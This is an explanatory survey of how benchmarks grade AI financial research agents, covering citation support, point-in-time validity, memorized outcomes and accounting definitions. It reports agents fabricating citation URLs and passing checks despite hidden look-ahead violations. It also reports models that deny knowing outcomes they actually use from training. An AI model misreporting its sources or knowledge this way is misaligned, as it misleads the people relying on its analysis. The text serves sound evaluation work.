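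### Comparing each claim with its citation

Deep-research agents write long reports with links. Experts cannot prepare a reference package for claims an agent has not yet made, so graders extract each claim from the report and compare it with the page the agent cited.

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) applied this method to reports on 25 large US companies. They collected 100 professional reports from two research firms, which they call A and B, and had agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all running on 2025 models, write reports in each firm's format. GPT-5 extracted the claims and their links, with an average of between 19 and 30 claims per report. GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the text of the linked page. If the text would not load, GPT-4o searched the web for the cited source.

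The table gives the results for Firm A's format, then Firm B's. Claims that the researchers could not check had generic, changeable or inaccessible links.

| Agent | Claim supported by its citation | Claim absent from its citation | Could not be checked | Links to high-trust websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% / 83.0% | 11.2% / 10.8% | 2.9% / 6.1% | 88.2% / 83.1% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% / 81.0% | 18.5% / 17.2% | 5.9% / 1.7% | 74.6% / 77.2% |
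| Gemini | 69.6% / 45.0% | 17.3% / 11.7% | 13.1% / 43.3% | 61.0% / 59.4% |
| Grok | 53.2% / 40.6% | 34.1% / 45.7% | 12.7% / 13.7% | 54.8% / 65.3% |

Haque and colleagues call the first column "factuality" and the second "hallucination", but both measure whether a claim matches its citation. One AI report put Amazon's share count at about 10.6 billion, which other evidence supports, but the linked article does not mention shares outstanding. Another gave the right value for Synopsys's takeover of Ansys, about $35 billion, but cited a press-release address that had never existed, according to the researchers' check of a web archive. A third said the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but cited a page from the regulator that gives the date as November 3. None of the three citations supports its claim, but only the last claim is wrong, so Grok's 34.1%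 is not a rate of invented facts.

Gemini's results show why the two kinds of failure need separate columns. Its share of supported claims fell by almost 25 percentage points when it switched to Firm B's format, although the companies and quarters were the same. The share of claims absent from their citations also fell, so the entire increase in failures came from links that the researchers could not use.

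Numbers fared worse than descriptions in seven of the eight combinations of agent and format. ESG scores (ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record) made up nearly a third of the unsupported numbers from OpenAI's agent. The largest group for Grok and Perplexity was items from financial statements, which a reviewer can usually check in a company filing.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, has a clearer scheme, in which the judge gives each claim one verdict on its citation and another on its factual accuracy. The judge may use only the pages the report cited for the first verdict, but all available evidence for the second. A source that supports only one component of a claim counts as partial support. Under this scheme, the Amazon share count could be judged accurate even if its citation failed.

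### Links to pages that never existed

Agents invent URLs often enough to affect the scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of links are fabricated, and argues that measures of citation support overstate reliability because they assume the cited pages exist.

The size of that error depends on how graders treat dead links. Suppose a report has 20 cited claims, of which 15 are supported by their sources, three are not and two have dead links. Counting the dead links as failures gives a score of 75%, while dropping them gives 83%. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts them as failures. The benchmark, from a consortium that includes the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, has 120 public tasks, 40 of which require a report. The grader extracts each statement with its link, removes duplicates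 and calculates the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement. OpenAI's agent scored 74.47% on the English tasks and 79.35% on the Chinese ones. Gemini's scored 56.94% and 73.16%, and Jina's, which specializes in search, scored 46.36% and 38.02%.

A working link to a relevant page is a low standard for a citation. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scores 14 models separately on working links, relevance and factual accuracy, and finds accuracy the weakest for every provider. When the models searched more, their accuracy fell while the other two scores stayed stable. A benchmark that checked only links and relevance would have missed the decline. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a judge whose first layer deliberately checks only that the cited document exists and is on topic. A citation passes this layer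 even if the claim goes well beyond the document, and a later layer deals with the overreach.

### A different test for professionals

The analysts' reports often contain no citations, so Haque and colleagues could not check them in the same way and instead had GPT-5.2 extract the claims and search the web for evidence. It confirmed 75.93% of the claims in Firm A's reports, failed to verify 19.35% and classed 4.72% as errors. For Firm B, it confirmed 51.08%. The paper lists Firm B's unverified claims and errors at 2.32% each, which leaves about 44% unaccounted for, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

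The percentages for OpenAI's agent and Firm A's analysts measure different things, so the agent's higher score of 86.0% doesn't show that it did better. The agent's claims had to match the pages it cited, while the analysts' claims could match anything the model found on the web. Amazon's share count failed the agent's test but would probably have passed the analysts'. The analysts were at a disadvantage in another way, because they also use private data that a web search cannot reach.

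Not all of the analysts' "errors" were mistakes. The researchers looked into some of them and found that the cause was usually rounding or conflicting evidence. One professional report put Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Momenta Pharmaceuticals at $6 billion. The model, which allowed a tolerance of 1%, marked this wrong because a press release implied a value of $6.5 billion. A reviewer would still object to the analysts' missing citations, but the comparison doesn't count them because the model finds the sources that the analysts left out.

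### Trusted websites and aging pages

Haque and colleagues sort links by website to judge whether an analyst should use a source. High-trust sites include those of the SEC, Reuters, CNBC and companies' investor-relations departments. Low-trust sites include X, Investing.com, Macrotrends and Seeking Alpha. This method is easy to automate but crude. Harrow's original 10-K and an amended one would both be on the SEC's website, so both would count as high-trust. For many questions, a company's own filing is also better evidence than a CNBC story about it, but the two rank equally.

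Li and colleagues use four tiers of authority, with official institutions and leading financial outlets together at the top. They multiply each page's authority score, which lies between 0 and 1, by a factor for age:

age factor = e^(−0.002 × age in days)

The factor halves roughly every year. If Harrow filed its 10-K 200 days before the agent wrote its report, the filing keeps 67% of its authority score. A leading financial newspaper's story about the filing, published the day before the report, keeps more than 99%. A preference for recent pages makes sense for market news, but it also cuts a five-year-old 10-K to about 3% of its score, even if the report needs a figure from that year and the 10-K is the right source.

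The average covers only the pages that load, so a report with one fresh SEC page and nine dead links would score as well on source quality as one with ten fresh SEC pages, though far worse on citation support. The scores were low. On the English tasks, OpenAI's agent earned 15.49 out of 100 and Gemini's 12.86. Jina's did best with 27.54, although its citation support was the weakest of the three. It seems to have found better or newer pages and then made claims that those pages did not support.

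A rubric written by experts counts for 80% of a report's final score, and citation support and source quality count for 10% each. Li and colleagues report the citation and source scores for only three of their 19 systems. The other 16 have final scores equal to 80% of their rubric scores, so they received nothing for citations or sources. The formulas give zero to a report without citations, which may explain some of these zeros. But a Perplexity agent is among the 16, and Haque and colleagues extracted roughly 25 to 30 claims from each Perplexity report and found that the cited pages supported most of them.

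The missing scores affect the ranking. OpenAI's agent has the highest report score on the English tasks, 71.84, but six systems beat it on the experts' rubric. It received nine points for citations and sources that none of those six could earn.

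## Grading time periods and what was known when

A newer document can be the wrong source for a question about what was known earlier. Suppose a lender wants to know whether the warning signs at Harrow Tools were visible in July 2025. Harrow's fiscal year ended on June 30, but it did not file its 10-K until weeks later. An agent that uses that 10-K can cite an excellent source, calculate everything correctly, and still give an answer that nobody could have reached in July.

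Point-in-time validity means using only information, states and record versions that were available and applicable at the date studied. Analysts call the use of later information look-ahead error. It does most damage in a backtest, where a researcher applies an investment rule to past data to see how much money it would have made. A rule that draws on later information looks more profitable than it could have been. Grading point-in-time validity is harder than checking that an answer covers the right year, because a single record can have several dates.

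### Four dates on one record

Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BuySideFlow*, distinguish four kinds of date in financial data. The examples in the table are invented.

| Date | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Period end | The last day that the figures cover | Harrow's fiscal 2025 ends on June 30, 2025 |
| Public disclosure | The day the information became public | Harrow files its 10-K on August 20 |
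| Effective date | The day a state of affairs begins, such as a job or an industry classification | Harrow's new finance chief starts on September 1 |
| Database entry | The day a data vendor added or changed the record | A vendor loads the 10-K figures on August 22 and corrects one in November |

One BuySideFlow task asks which funds a certain manager was running as of December 24, 2025, counting only appointments that were both in force and public by then. One appointment took effect on December 23 but did not become public until December 25, so the right answer leaves that fund out. An answer given with hindsight would include it, because the manager was already running the fund on December 24. Which answer a query returns from the same record depends on whether it uses the column for the effective date or the one for the publication date.

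DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved the disclosure date during the task, and the record was still in its context when it submitted. But its final query checked only the appointment dates and included the fund. Earlier in the run, the model had corrected a wrong column name because the database returned an error, but a query that ignores a disclosure date doesn't produce an error.

In this data, 10,710 (65%) of the 16,541 manager appointments that took effect between January 2024 and September 2025 became public only afterwards. Database dates are a poor substitute for disclosure dates, since a vendor may load a record days after publication, and a last-update date may reflect a much later correction. Bo and colleagues accept the database entry date only where a task calls for it or explicitly allows it as a substitute.

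### Three conditions and three ways to break them

BuySideFlow has 408 Chinese-language tasks on shares, funds, bonds and the wider economy, based on questions collected at a securities firm. Agents write SQL, sometimes combined with Python, to query a frozen copy of a commercial Chinese financial database with 110 tables, rather than searching for filings. The copy dates from April 2026 and includes a lot of data from after the dates the tasks concern. For one task about October 2023, the researchers' extract included 1,554 rows of financial data that became public after the cutoff, which the agent has to exclude itself.

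A program is point-in-time valid if it meets three conditions:

1. Every input that affects a historical decision was available by the cutoff, even if the program used it only to filter records or choose a method.
2. Listing status, index membership and classifications match the historical date that the task specifies.
3. Where a record has several versions, the program picks the one the task requires from those available by the cutoff.

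About 76% of the tasks have a disclosure cutoff, 67% depend on a historical state, and 57% require a choice between versions. A program can choose the wrong version even if it discards everything published after the cutoff. If Harrow restated its fiscal 2024 accounts in May 2025, a program studying July 2025 could use only documents published by then and still pick up the figures that the restatement replaced. When a task covers several dates, the conditions apply to each date separately. A program may use later share prices to measure how a past stock selection performed, but not to make the selection.

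Bo and colleagues sort violations into three types. In the simplest, the program misreads a date. For example, it uses an annual report for a December decision because the reporting period ends in December, although the company didn't publish the report until the following March.

Another type of error is using a company's present status instead of its past status. One task covers Chinese machinery companies listed on October 31, 2023, but Qwen3.6-Plus filtered for companies listed now. This can drop companies that have since left the exchange. Companies often leave because they are doing badly, so a backtest on the remaining ones would tend to overstate the investment rule's performance.

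The last type is a faulty reconstruction of history, where the program uses the right historical table and interprets its dates correctly but combines the records wrongly. One task asks for funds that belonged to a given category on February 16, 2026. The vendor might have classed a fund as a bond fund in 2023 and as a mixed fund in 2025. A correct search for bond funds first finds the fund's latest applicable classification, which is "mixed", and then rejects the fund. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program matched the reference answer even though it performed these steps in the wrong order. It kept only records in the wanted category and then took the latest of those, which for the example fund would be the obsolete entry from 2023.

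### Industry weights in a stock index

A task about the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, shows how easily the right cutoff can go with the wrong history. The agent must find the three industries with the largest total weight at each dated snapshot of the index during 2025, through December 31. A correct program goes through four steps for every snapshot:

- It reads the companies in the index on that date and their weights.
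- It finds the industry classifications that were public and in force on that date.
- If a company has several eligible classification records, it selects the applicable version.
- It adds up the weights by industry and ranks the totals.

If a company moves from industry A to industry B in July, its weight in March still belongs to industry A. An agent might get this wrong by treating December 31 as the cutoff and applying every company's classification on that day to the whole year. The end date only limits which snapshots the answer covers, and each snapshot still needs the classification that was valid on its own date.

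In a hypothetical example, industry A has 8.4% of the index in March, including 0.6% from the company that later moves, and industry C has 8.0%, so industry A is third. Using December's classifications lowers industry A to 7.8% and wrongly puts industry C third. If industry C had only 7.5%, industry A would stay third, and an answer that gave only the names would be correct despite the mistake.

### Half of the passing runs

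Bo and colleagues tested nine configurations, each a model paired with agent software, on all 408 tasks. The best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, produced the right output 36.8% of the time, and the worst 16.2%. The team then audited all nine on the same 100 tasks, which gave 900 runs. Of the 380 runs that passed the result check, 193 (50.8%) contained at least one confirmed violation, as did 66.3% of the 520 runs that failed.

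GPT-6.1 Sol first reviewed each program and its trace and proposed labels with evidence. Human experts then checked the evidence and decided on the labels. They could confirm a violation only if the faulty step had run and contributed to the output or to a decision the task required. An unusual method did not count as a violation if it respected the dates.

A financial data scientist who could not see the audit's labels annotated 200 of the runs. The annotator and the audit agreed on whether a run contained any violation in 182 cases (91%). Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.818. Kappa was lower, at 0.580, for faulty reconstruction, which the audit found 57 times and the annotator 28 times. Among the 83 passing runs in this sample, the audit found violations in 39 and the annotator in 34. The audit's stricter reading of the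 rules may therefore account for a few points of the 50.8%, but the share would still be around 40% under the annotator's labels.

Two rules about listing status were also open to dispute, and the auditors had applied them inconsistently. The share ranges from 49.5% to 52.1%, depending on how one treats these rules.

Guidance on point-in-time rules seems to help, but only partly. With it, the share of all tasks that GPT-5.5 passed in one agent system rose from 26.2% to 35.0%. On the 100 audited tasks, the number of runs with violations fell from 66 to 54. Runs with faulty reconstruction rose from 19 to 27, perhaps because the agent tried to rebuild the history more often. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the guidance may not explain the whole change.

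### Changing the data to expose the mistake

A correct output shows that a program works on one copy of the database. To test whether the violations could change an answer, Bo and colleagues altered the data so that the neglected rule would matter. For a program that ignores disclosure dates, they might delay an announcement until after the cutoff. They then ran the agent's program and the reference program on the altered data and compared the outputs.

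Of the 193 passing runs with violations, 113 (58.5%) either gave a different answer from the reference or crashed. That somewhat understates the rate, because the team inspected 58 of the 193 without running them. Among the 135 they tried to run, the rate was 84%. They also tested 40 passing runs with no recorded violation, and 11 of those diverged or failed. Some of the 11 may contain violations that the audit missed, while four could not handle a missing value.

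The researchers chose the alterations to trigger the mistakes, so 58.5% is not the chance that such a program will fail in ordinary use. Some of the events are common, as the figures on late announcements show, but others may be rare.

The test also exposed errors in three of the experts' own reference programs for the 39 tasks it covered. Correcting these errors did not change the published answers, which is presumably why four rounds of review had missed them. The reference programs for the other 369 tasks have not gone through this test.

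Expert audits are slow, so the team also wrote an automatic checker that scans a program's text for known patterns, such as a missing test on a disclosure date. It flagged 200 of the 883 programs that the agents submitted, and 188 of those had a confirmed violation, a precision of 94.0%. Flagging at random would have had a precision of about 61%, the share of all programs with violations. The checker found only 34.9% of the programs with violations, and only 25.4% of those that had violations but produced correct output. A flag is therefore a strong reason to inspect a program, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the program has no violations. Detection also varied by type of violation, from 92.0% for present status used as past status to 13.1% for misread dates.

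### When the output is right anyway

A client who wanted a list of funds and received the correct list has lost nothing. Some violations may never cause harm, because the event that would expose them doesn't happen in that market. Marking the answer wrong would also hide the difference between an agent that finds the right funds and one that doesn't.

The argument is weaker when somebody will use the program again. A fund manager may run the same screen every month, or on a hundred past dates in a backtest, and a late announcement or a delisting could change the output of any run. Even for a single answer, the client can know that the violation was harmless only if a reviewer has checked, and an auditable answer is largely meant to spare the reviewer that work. In the CFA Institute's worked cases, likewise, a good outcome does not excuse a person's careless method.

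Bo and colleagues report result accuracy and violations separately, which seems right because readers can then give violations as much weight as their use requires. The violation rates can't be used to rank the agents, because each agent passed a different set of tasks and ran only once on each. The data also come from one vendor in one country. An agent that reads SEC filings faces different traps, so we can't assume that half of its correct answers would also break the rules.

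### Fixing the date and blocking later documents

Most benchmarks use controls that take less work than an expert audit. The simplest is to put the date in the question, as BigFinanceBench and FinSearchComp do, so that a rubric can test the period directly. A rubric can fail an answer with the wrong period on one criterion or give the whole answer zero. But a date in the question does not stop an agent from reading later documents. The date can also be ambiguous, since "as of December 24" could refer to the managers in office that day or to those publicly known by then.

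A stronger control is to make later documents impossible to retrieve. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes FinanceGym, a benchmark of 400 questions for agents that write research reports. The agent has no access to the live web. It searches a private collection of more than 100 million articles, and the search server returns only those dated on or before the question's cutoff. If the team detects a leak, the whole run is void.

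The rubrics contain pre-cutoff criteria, which cover facts the agent could have found, and post-cutoff criteria, which cover what happened next. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 50.1% of the available credit on pre-cutoff criteria and 9.9% on post-cutoff criteria, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 46.8% and 12.8%. Separate scores help a reviewer, who can trace a fact to a document but can only judge whether a forecast was reasonable. A low post-cutoff score does not necessarily mean poor work, because some events were unforeseeable.

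The filter works only if the dates are accurate. Software extracts them from the web pages, and a publisher can revise an article without changing the date at the top. A search system can also leak later information through its stored records. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze a collection in which every document had passed the date filter, but let the search tool use records of later queries. The tool then found 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points more of the relevant tables and passages than it did with only earlier queries.

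### Certificates for each run

*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the date test to every record that an agent sees. The agents manage an imaginary $1 million portfolio of shares in large US companies, and they can see a record only if it was available by the time of the decision. A company filing counts as available once the SEC's EDGAR system has accepted it, and a news story counts 30 minutes after publication. Economic statistics appear as they stood at the time, without later revisions.

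Each run produces a contamination certificate marked PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The UNKNOWN mark is valuable because a missing record of what the agent saw is not evidence that it saw nothing improper. A reviewer can also look up when an individual record became available, which is closer to an auditor's file than a general assurance that the test was clean.

The certificate also accounts for when each model's training data ends. All five models in the main comparison passed because their knowledge cutoffs fall before the test period of March 2 to May 1, 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the narrowest margin, with a cutoff of about January 2026. Cai and colleagues caution that such audits reduce the risk of leakage but do not prove its absence. The test period also covers only 44 trading days, and they do not claim that the returns demonstrate investment skill.

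### What the model learned in training

A date filter controls what an agent reads during a run, but not what the model learned in training. That knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and neither a date in the question nor a restricted search engine changes them. The BuySideFlow audit leaves this problem out of its scope. The problem is probably less serious there than in forecasting, because the figures in the output come from database queries that a reviewer can inspect.

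Telling a model to ignore information after a given date does not stop it from using that information. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before this artificial cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters after its training data actually ended, it was right 40% of the time.

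Telling a newer model to answer as of an earlier date changed how it described its answers but barely changed their accuracy. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated US facts, such as inflation rates and share prices, each with a few possible answers. When GPT-5 was told to answer as of a date before the event, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%, compared with about 27% for guessing. Asked to predict Intel's closing price for January 2021 as though it were still December 2020, it denied knowing the outcome and picked the correct $55.51, which would look like a forecast in a trace.

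Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that inspecting a model's forecasts cannot separate forecasting skill from memory of the outcome. If the model saw the outcome in training, an accurate forecast could come from either. An inaccurate forecast is no more informative, because the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome.

How much this matters depends on the question. Copying Harrow's fiscal 2025 revenue from its 10-K gives the same figure whether or not the model's training data covers 2026, and most of the work in BigFinanceBench is of this kind. But someone who knew the outcome would probably choose a different growth rate or judge different risks to be important. FinanceGym's post-cutoff criteria are the most exposed to this problem. Its articles come from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7's training data runs to about January 2026, so that data may include some of the outcomes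 the model was supposed to anticipate. The model's score of 9.9% suggests that it gained little from this, but doesn't rule out some benefit.

Researchers have tried to deal with the problem by training models only on text from before a fixed date, as in *DatedGPT* (2026). Qian and colleagues tested several such models, all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and found them close to guessing on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. These models are too small to replace the ones people use for research. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) instead weaken the influence of memorized outcomes while an existing model is answering, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

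Testing only on events after the training cutoff keeps models from relying on remembered outcomes, if the cutoff is accurate, but leaves little data for recent models. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a check for older periods. The researcher gives the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, with no news or figures, and sees whether it predicts a direction for the outcome. If it does, its forecasts for that company and date are suspect. A model that passes this check might still recall the outcome when given a different prompt.

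Few studies document any of this fully. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 papers on trading with language models, chosen to cover the main designs. None of the 14 papers to which the test applied fully documented when each input became available. None of the 16 papers assessed on what the model might remember documented it fully, and 11 reported nothing relevant. Xu and colleagues add that every new model needs its own check before anyone reuses an old test period. OpenPM's test period, spring 2026, came after the training data of the five models that passed, but a model trained since then may have learned about it.

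## Grading accounting definitions and adjustments

An agent can find the right source and period but still use the wrong definition of profit. One BigFinanceBench question tests this with Dayforce, which sells payroll and human-resources software. It asks whether management's adjusted EBIT for last year is overstated, and by how much, if one treats capitalized software as a real cost. The question is two sentences long, and Wang and colleagues grade the answer on 30 criteria worth 91 points.

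When a company develops software, accounting rules can require it to capitalize part of the cost, which means recording it as an asset. The company then charges that amount against profit gradually over the following years, as amortization, rather than all at once. The cost of capitalized software in a given year can therefore mean either the amount the company spent on it that year or the amortization it charged that year, which covers current and earlier spending. For Dayforce in 2024, the first was $90.1 million and the second was $70.7 million.

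### From GAAP profit to adjusted profit

Dayforce's management starts with operating profit under GAAP and adds back three groups of costs. Accountants call this kind of reconciliation a bridge.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Operating profit under GAAP | 104.1 |
| Stock-based pay | + 156.6 |
| Amortization | + 120.0 |
| Other | + 29.8 |
| Management's adjusted EBIT | 410.5 |

The rubric calls the first line "GAAP EBIT", which is loose wording because GAAP does not define EBIT.

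To answer the question, an agent has to find out whether the adjusted figure still includes any cost for capitalized software. The "Other" line consists of $19.8 million of restructuring costs, $9.0 million of fair-value adjustments and $1.0 million of financing fees, and the stock-based pay line contains no software amortization either. Any software amortization that management removed must therefore be in the $120.0 million line. The bridge doesn't break that line down, so the agent has to search other filings to find that $70.7 million relates to capitalized software and $49.3 million to other assets.

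The adjusted EBIT of $410.5 million includes no cost for capitalized software, because management removed the amortization and the year's capitalized spending never reached the income statement. The reference answer deducts that spending, which gives 410.5 − 90.1 = $320.4 million, so adjusted EBIT is overstated by $90.1 million.

Suppose an agent skips the search and assumes that the whole $120.0 million came from acquisitions. It would then treat adjusted EBIT as a figure that already deducts the $70.7 million of software amortization. Replacing that amortization with the year's $90.1 million of spending would lower profit by only $19.4 million (90.1 − 70.7). The subtraction is correct, but it relies on a wrong definition of adjusted EBIT.

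Another analyst might fully understand the bridge but deduct a different cost. Under GAAP, companies expense capitalized software through amortization, so this analyst would deduct the amortization that management excluded instead of the year's spending, which gives 410.5 − 70.7 = $339.8 million.

| Treatment of capitalized software | Deduction ($ million) | Adjusted EBIT ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
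| No cost, as in management's figure | 0 | 410.5 |
| Amortization for the year | 70.7 | 339.8 |
| Spending during the year | 90.1 | 320.4 |

The benchmark's choice of $320.4 million is probably better. People who distrust capitalization usually object that it delays the cost, and deducting amortization would still delay it. But the question's phrase "capitalized software expense" could easily mean amortization, which is the part a company records as an expense.

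The question writer should tell the agent to deduct the amount capitalized during the year ended December 31, 2024, instead of the amortization, so that only one answer is right. The writer should also tell it to leave management's other adjustments in place. Otherwise, an analyst who also regards stock-based pay as a real cost would reach 320.4 − 156.6 = $163.8 million. BigFinanceBench's rules require writers to state non-obvious assumptions like these.

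### What Regulation G requires

When a listed company publicly discloses material information that includes a non-GAAP measure, Regulation G, which the SEC adopted in 2003, requires it to reconcile that measure to the nearest GAAP measure. The reconciliation must show the numbers in a schedule or another clear format. For a forecast, the company must provide the numbers only as far as it can without unreasonable effort. The non-GAAP measure must not be misleading in its context. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K covers SEC filings and requires the company to give the GAAP measure equal or greater prominence.

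Regulation G requires companies to disclose their adjustments but does not standardize them. Two companies can both report "adjusted EBIT" when only one has removed stock-based pay, as long as each publishes a reconciliation. A reconciliation is a good starting point for a reference answer, but it can combine several costs in one line, as Dayforce's does with amortization, so someone may still have to search for the detail.

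### Naming the exact figure

The simplest way to grade whether an agent used the right definition is to require the number that definition produces. The Dayforce rubric gives four points for identifying $410.5 million as management's adjusted EBIT and two for identifying $104.1 million as the GAAP figure. An agent that confuses the two measures will lose points, because different definitions rarely produce the same number.

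Bell's adjusted margin for Harrow Tools matched the correct GAAP margin for a different year, so a criterion that required only 12.0% would have passed it. A criterion that also required $60 million of operating income would have revealed the mistake.

Checking for an exact figure also doesn't show why an agent was wrong. An agent that miscopies $410.5 million as $401.5 million loses the same four points as one that misunderstands adjusted EBIT and reports $104.1 million. A reviewer would want to know which error occurred, because the second is likely to recur with other companies.

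The analyst who answers $339.8 million could earn the points for the bridge and the breakdown of amortization, explain the choice clearly, and still fail the final answer. The rubric could instead list a value for each accepted convention, as Lee and colleagues' software does. But its writer would first have to decide whether amortization is an acceptable reading here, so it would be easier to reword the question.

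### Marking the formula separately

*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) grades the formula separately. Its 3,350 questions cover 234 financial indicators, including accounting ratios, measures of share-price movements and economic statistics. The questions span the United States and China and draw on data from 800 listed companies.

One question asks for IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets from 2019 to 2021. The agent has to identify the formula (total liabilities divided by total assets), find six figures, calculate three ratios and report the smallest. The benchmark grades these stages separately as formula, data, calculation and answer.

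A language model first divides the agent's response into those four parts. A program then compares the numbers with the reference values, allowing for small differences. An LLM judge marks the formula on a three-point scale:

- 2 if it is equivalent to the reference formula, even with different notation or variable names.
- 1 if it has the right general structure but a substantive error, such as a missing term or an inverted fraction.
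- 0 if it is unrelated to the indicator or missing.

An agent that gives the right answer without stating a formula gets no credit for the formula. This suits a test of auditability, since a reviewer shouldn't have to work out the formula from the result.

Most systems scored above 70% on formulas, but the best reached only about 40% on final answers, so knowing how to define a standard ratio was not the main obstacle. For the three models run as agents with search and Python, harder questions had little effect on formula scores, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on final answers fell from about 52% on easy questions to below 30% on hard ones.

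One weakness of a separate formula mark is that each indicator has one reference formula, although analysts may use several. Return on equity, for example, is net income divided by shareholders' equity, but equity changes during the year. If a company earns $40 million and its equity rises from $180 million to $220 million, its return is 20.0% on average equity and 18.2% on closing equity. Yang and colleagues count using a closing balance as a typical partial error when the reference formula requires an average. That is fair if the question specifies an average, but otherwise it penalizes a common convention.

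The second weakness is that the labels in formulas can be ambiguous. Bell could write "operating income ÷ revenue", earn full marks for the formula, and then use adjusted operating income. The error would lower only the data mark, so it would look like a failure to find the right number.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about cases like Dayforce. The indicators that Yang and colleagues selected have textbook formulas, but no textbook lists what Dayforce's management removed from its profit in 2024.

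### Looking up a figure by its tag

A machine-readable filing offers a way to check what a number means without relying on its label. Companies submit their financial statements to the SEC in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which attaches a tag to each number. For Harrow's operating income, the tagged record might contain the following:

| Part of the record | Harrow example |
|---|---|
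| Concept | OperatingIncomeLoss |
| Entity | Harrow's SEC identification number |
| Period | July 1, 2024 to June 30, 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 60,000,000 |

The concept usually comes from the US GAAP taxonomy, a dictionary published by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules. The taxonomy defines each concept and specifies whether it applies to a single date or a period. A record can also have labels called dimensions, which might limit a figure to one business segment.

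Filings also contain calculation links, which specify how concepts add up. To calculate operating income, the links give gross profit a weight of +1 and operating expenses a weight of −1. Harrow has $200 million of gross profit and $140 million of operating expenses, so the total is $60 million, which matches the reported figure. If the company had reported $62 million, a program could detect the discrepancy.

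A grader could use these records to check an answer about Harrow. Ruiz's $60 million matches the right concept, company, period and unit. Bell's $66 million covers calendar 2025, which is the wrong period, so it fails whether or not the adjustment is correct.

### Sixty-seven audits

*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes an auditing task built from XBRL records, with 67 cases drawn from 50 filings for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. The researchers looked for filings in which automated checks by the industry group XBRL US had flagged a possible problem, but did not show those warnings to the agents.

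Each case gives the agent a filing, a concept and a period. The agent must submit both the number the company reported and the number it should have reported for the filing to be consistent and follow the tagging rules. If the agent finds no problem, the two numbers are the same.

A program checks the submission in a fixed order. It looks first at whether the submission is valid, then at the reported value and finally at the calculated value, and it records only the first failure. The researchers combined six models with five kinds of agent software and ran each combination three times. These are the averages for five of the 30 combinations:

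| Agent software and model | Correct | Wrong calculated value | Wrong reported value | Invalid submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.7% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.7% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.3% | 52.2% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| ReAct with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-9B | 13.9% | 84.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

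The first row shows the best of all 30 results. The six models did not include the strongest available when the researchers revised the paper in October 2026, so newer agents may do better. The software also affected the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 was correct in 46.8% of cases in OpenClaw but 15.9% in ReAct, where most submissions were invalid.

No combination gave the wrong reported value more than 3.5% of the time, whereas finding the data was the main difficulty in FinDeepIndicator. The likely reason is that Peng and colleagues told the agent which filing, concept and period to use and gave it tools to search the tags. Finding the number is fairly easy once the definition is settled. Agents in FinDeepIndicator had to search the open web and decide for themselves which figures fit the formula.

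The errors in the calculated value are harder to interpret, because some of them may involve no arithmetic. Suppose Harrow pays $12 million to develop software and tags the amount as −12 million under a concept that means "payments". The concept already describes money going out, so the value should be positive. If an agent submits −12 million as both the reported and the calculated value, the program records a calculation error, although the agent copied the reported number correctly and its mistake was to apply the concept incorrectly.

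### Measures without a standard tag

Tags are least useful for the adjusted measures that cause most of the problems. The US GAAP taxonomy defines GAAP concepts, so it has no tag for Dayforce's adjusted EBIT. SEC rules require companies to tag their financial statements and notes, but generally not the adjusted figures in an earnings release or in management's discussion of results. A grader looking for the $410.5 million may therefore find no tag to check.

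The components of the bridge are easier to find. Operating profit is a GAAP figure, and companies also tag stock-based pay and spending on software when these appear in the financial statements. But a component in the bridge may not match the tagged figure with the same name, so somebody still has to read the reconciliation. For example, management might include payroll taxes in its adjustment for stock-based pay, while the tagged expense leaves them out.

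Companies can also create their own tags when the taxonomy has no suitable concept. A custom tag lets software find the same item in the company's next filing, but the company defines the tag, so it may not be comparable with another company's. Ordinary tags can be wrong too, as in the cases Peng and colleagues collected. A benchmark that uses unchecked tags as its answer key could mark an agent's correct answer wrong.

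Even an accurate tag only identifies a number. If Dayforce's software spending and software amortization were both tagged accurately, the agent would still have to decide which one the client regards as the real cost.

### Are definitions worth only 5.8% of the points?

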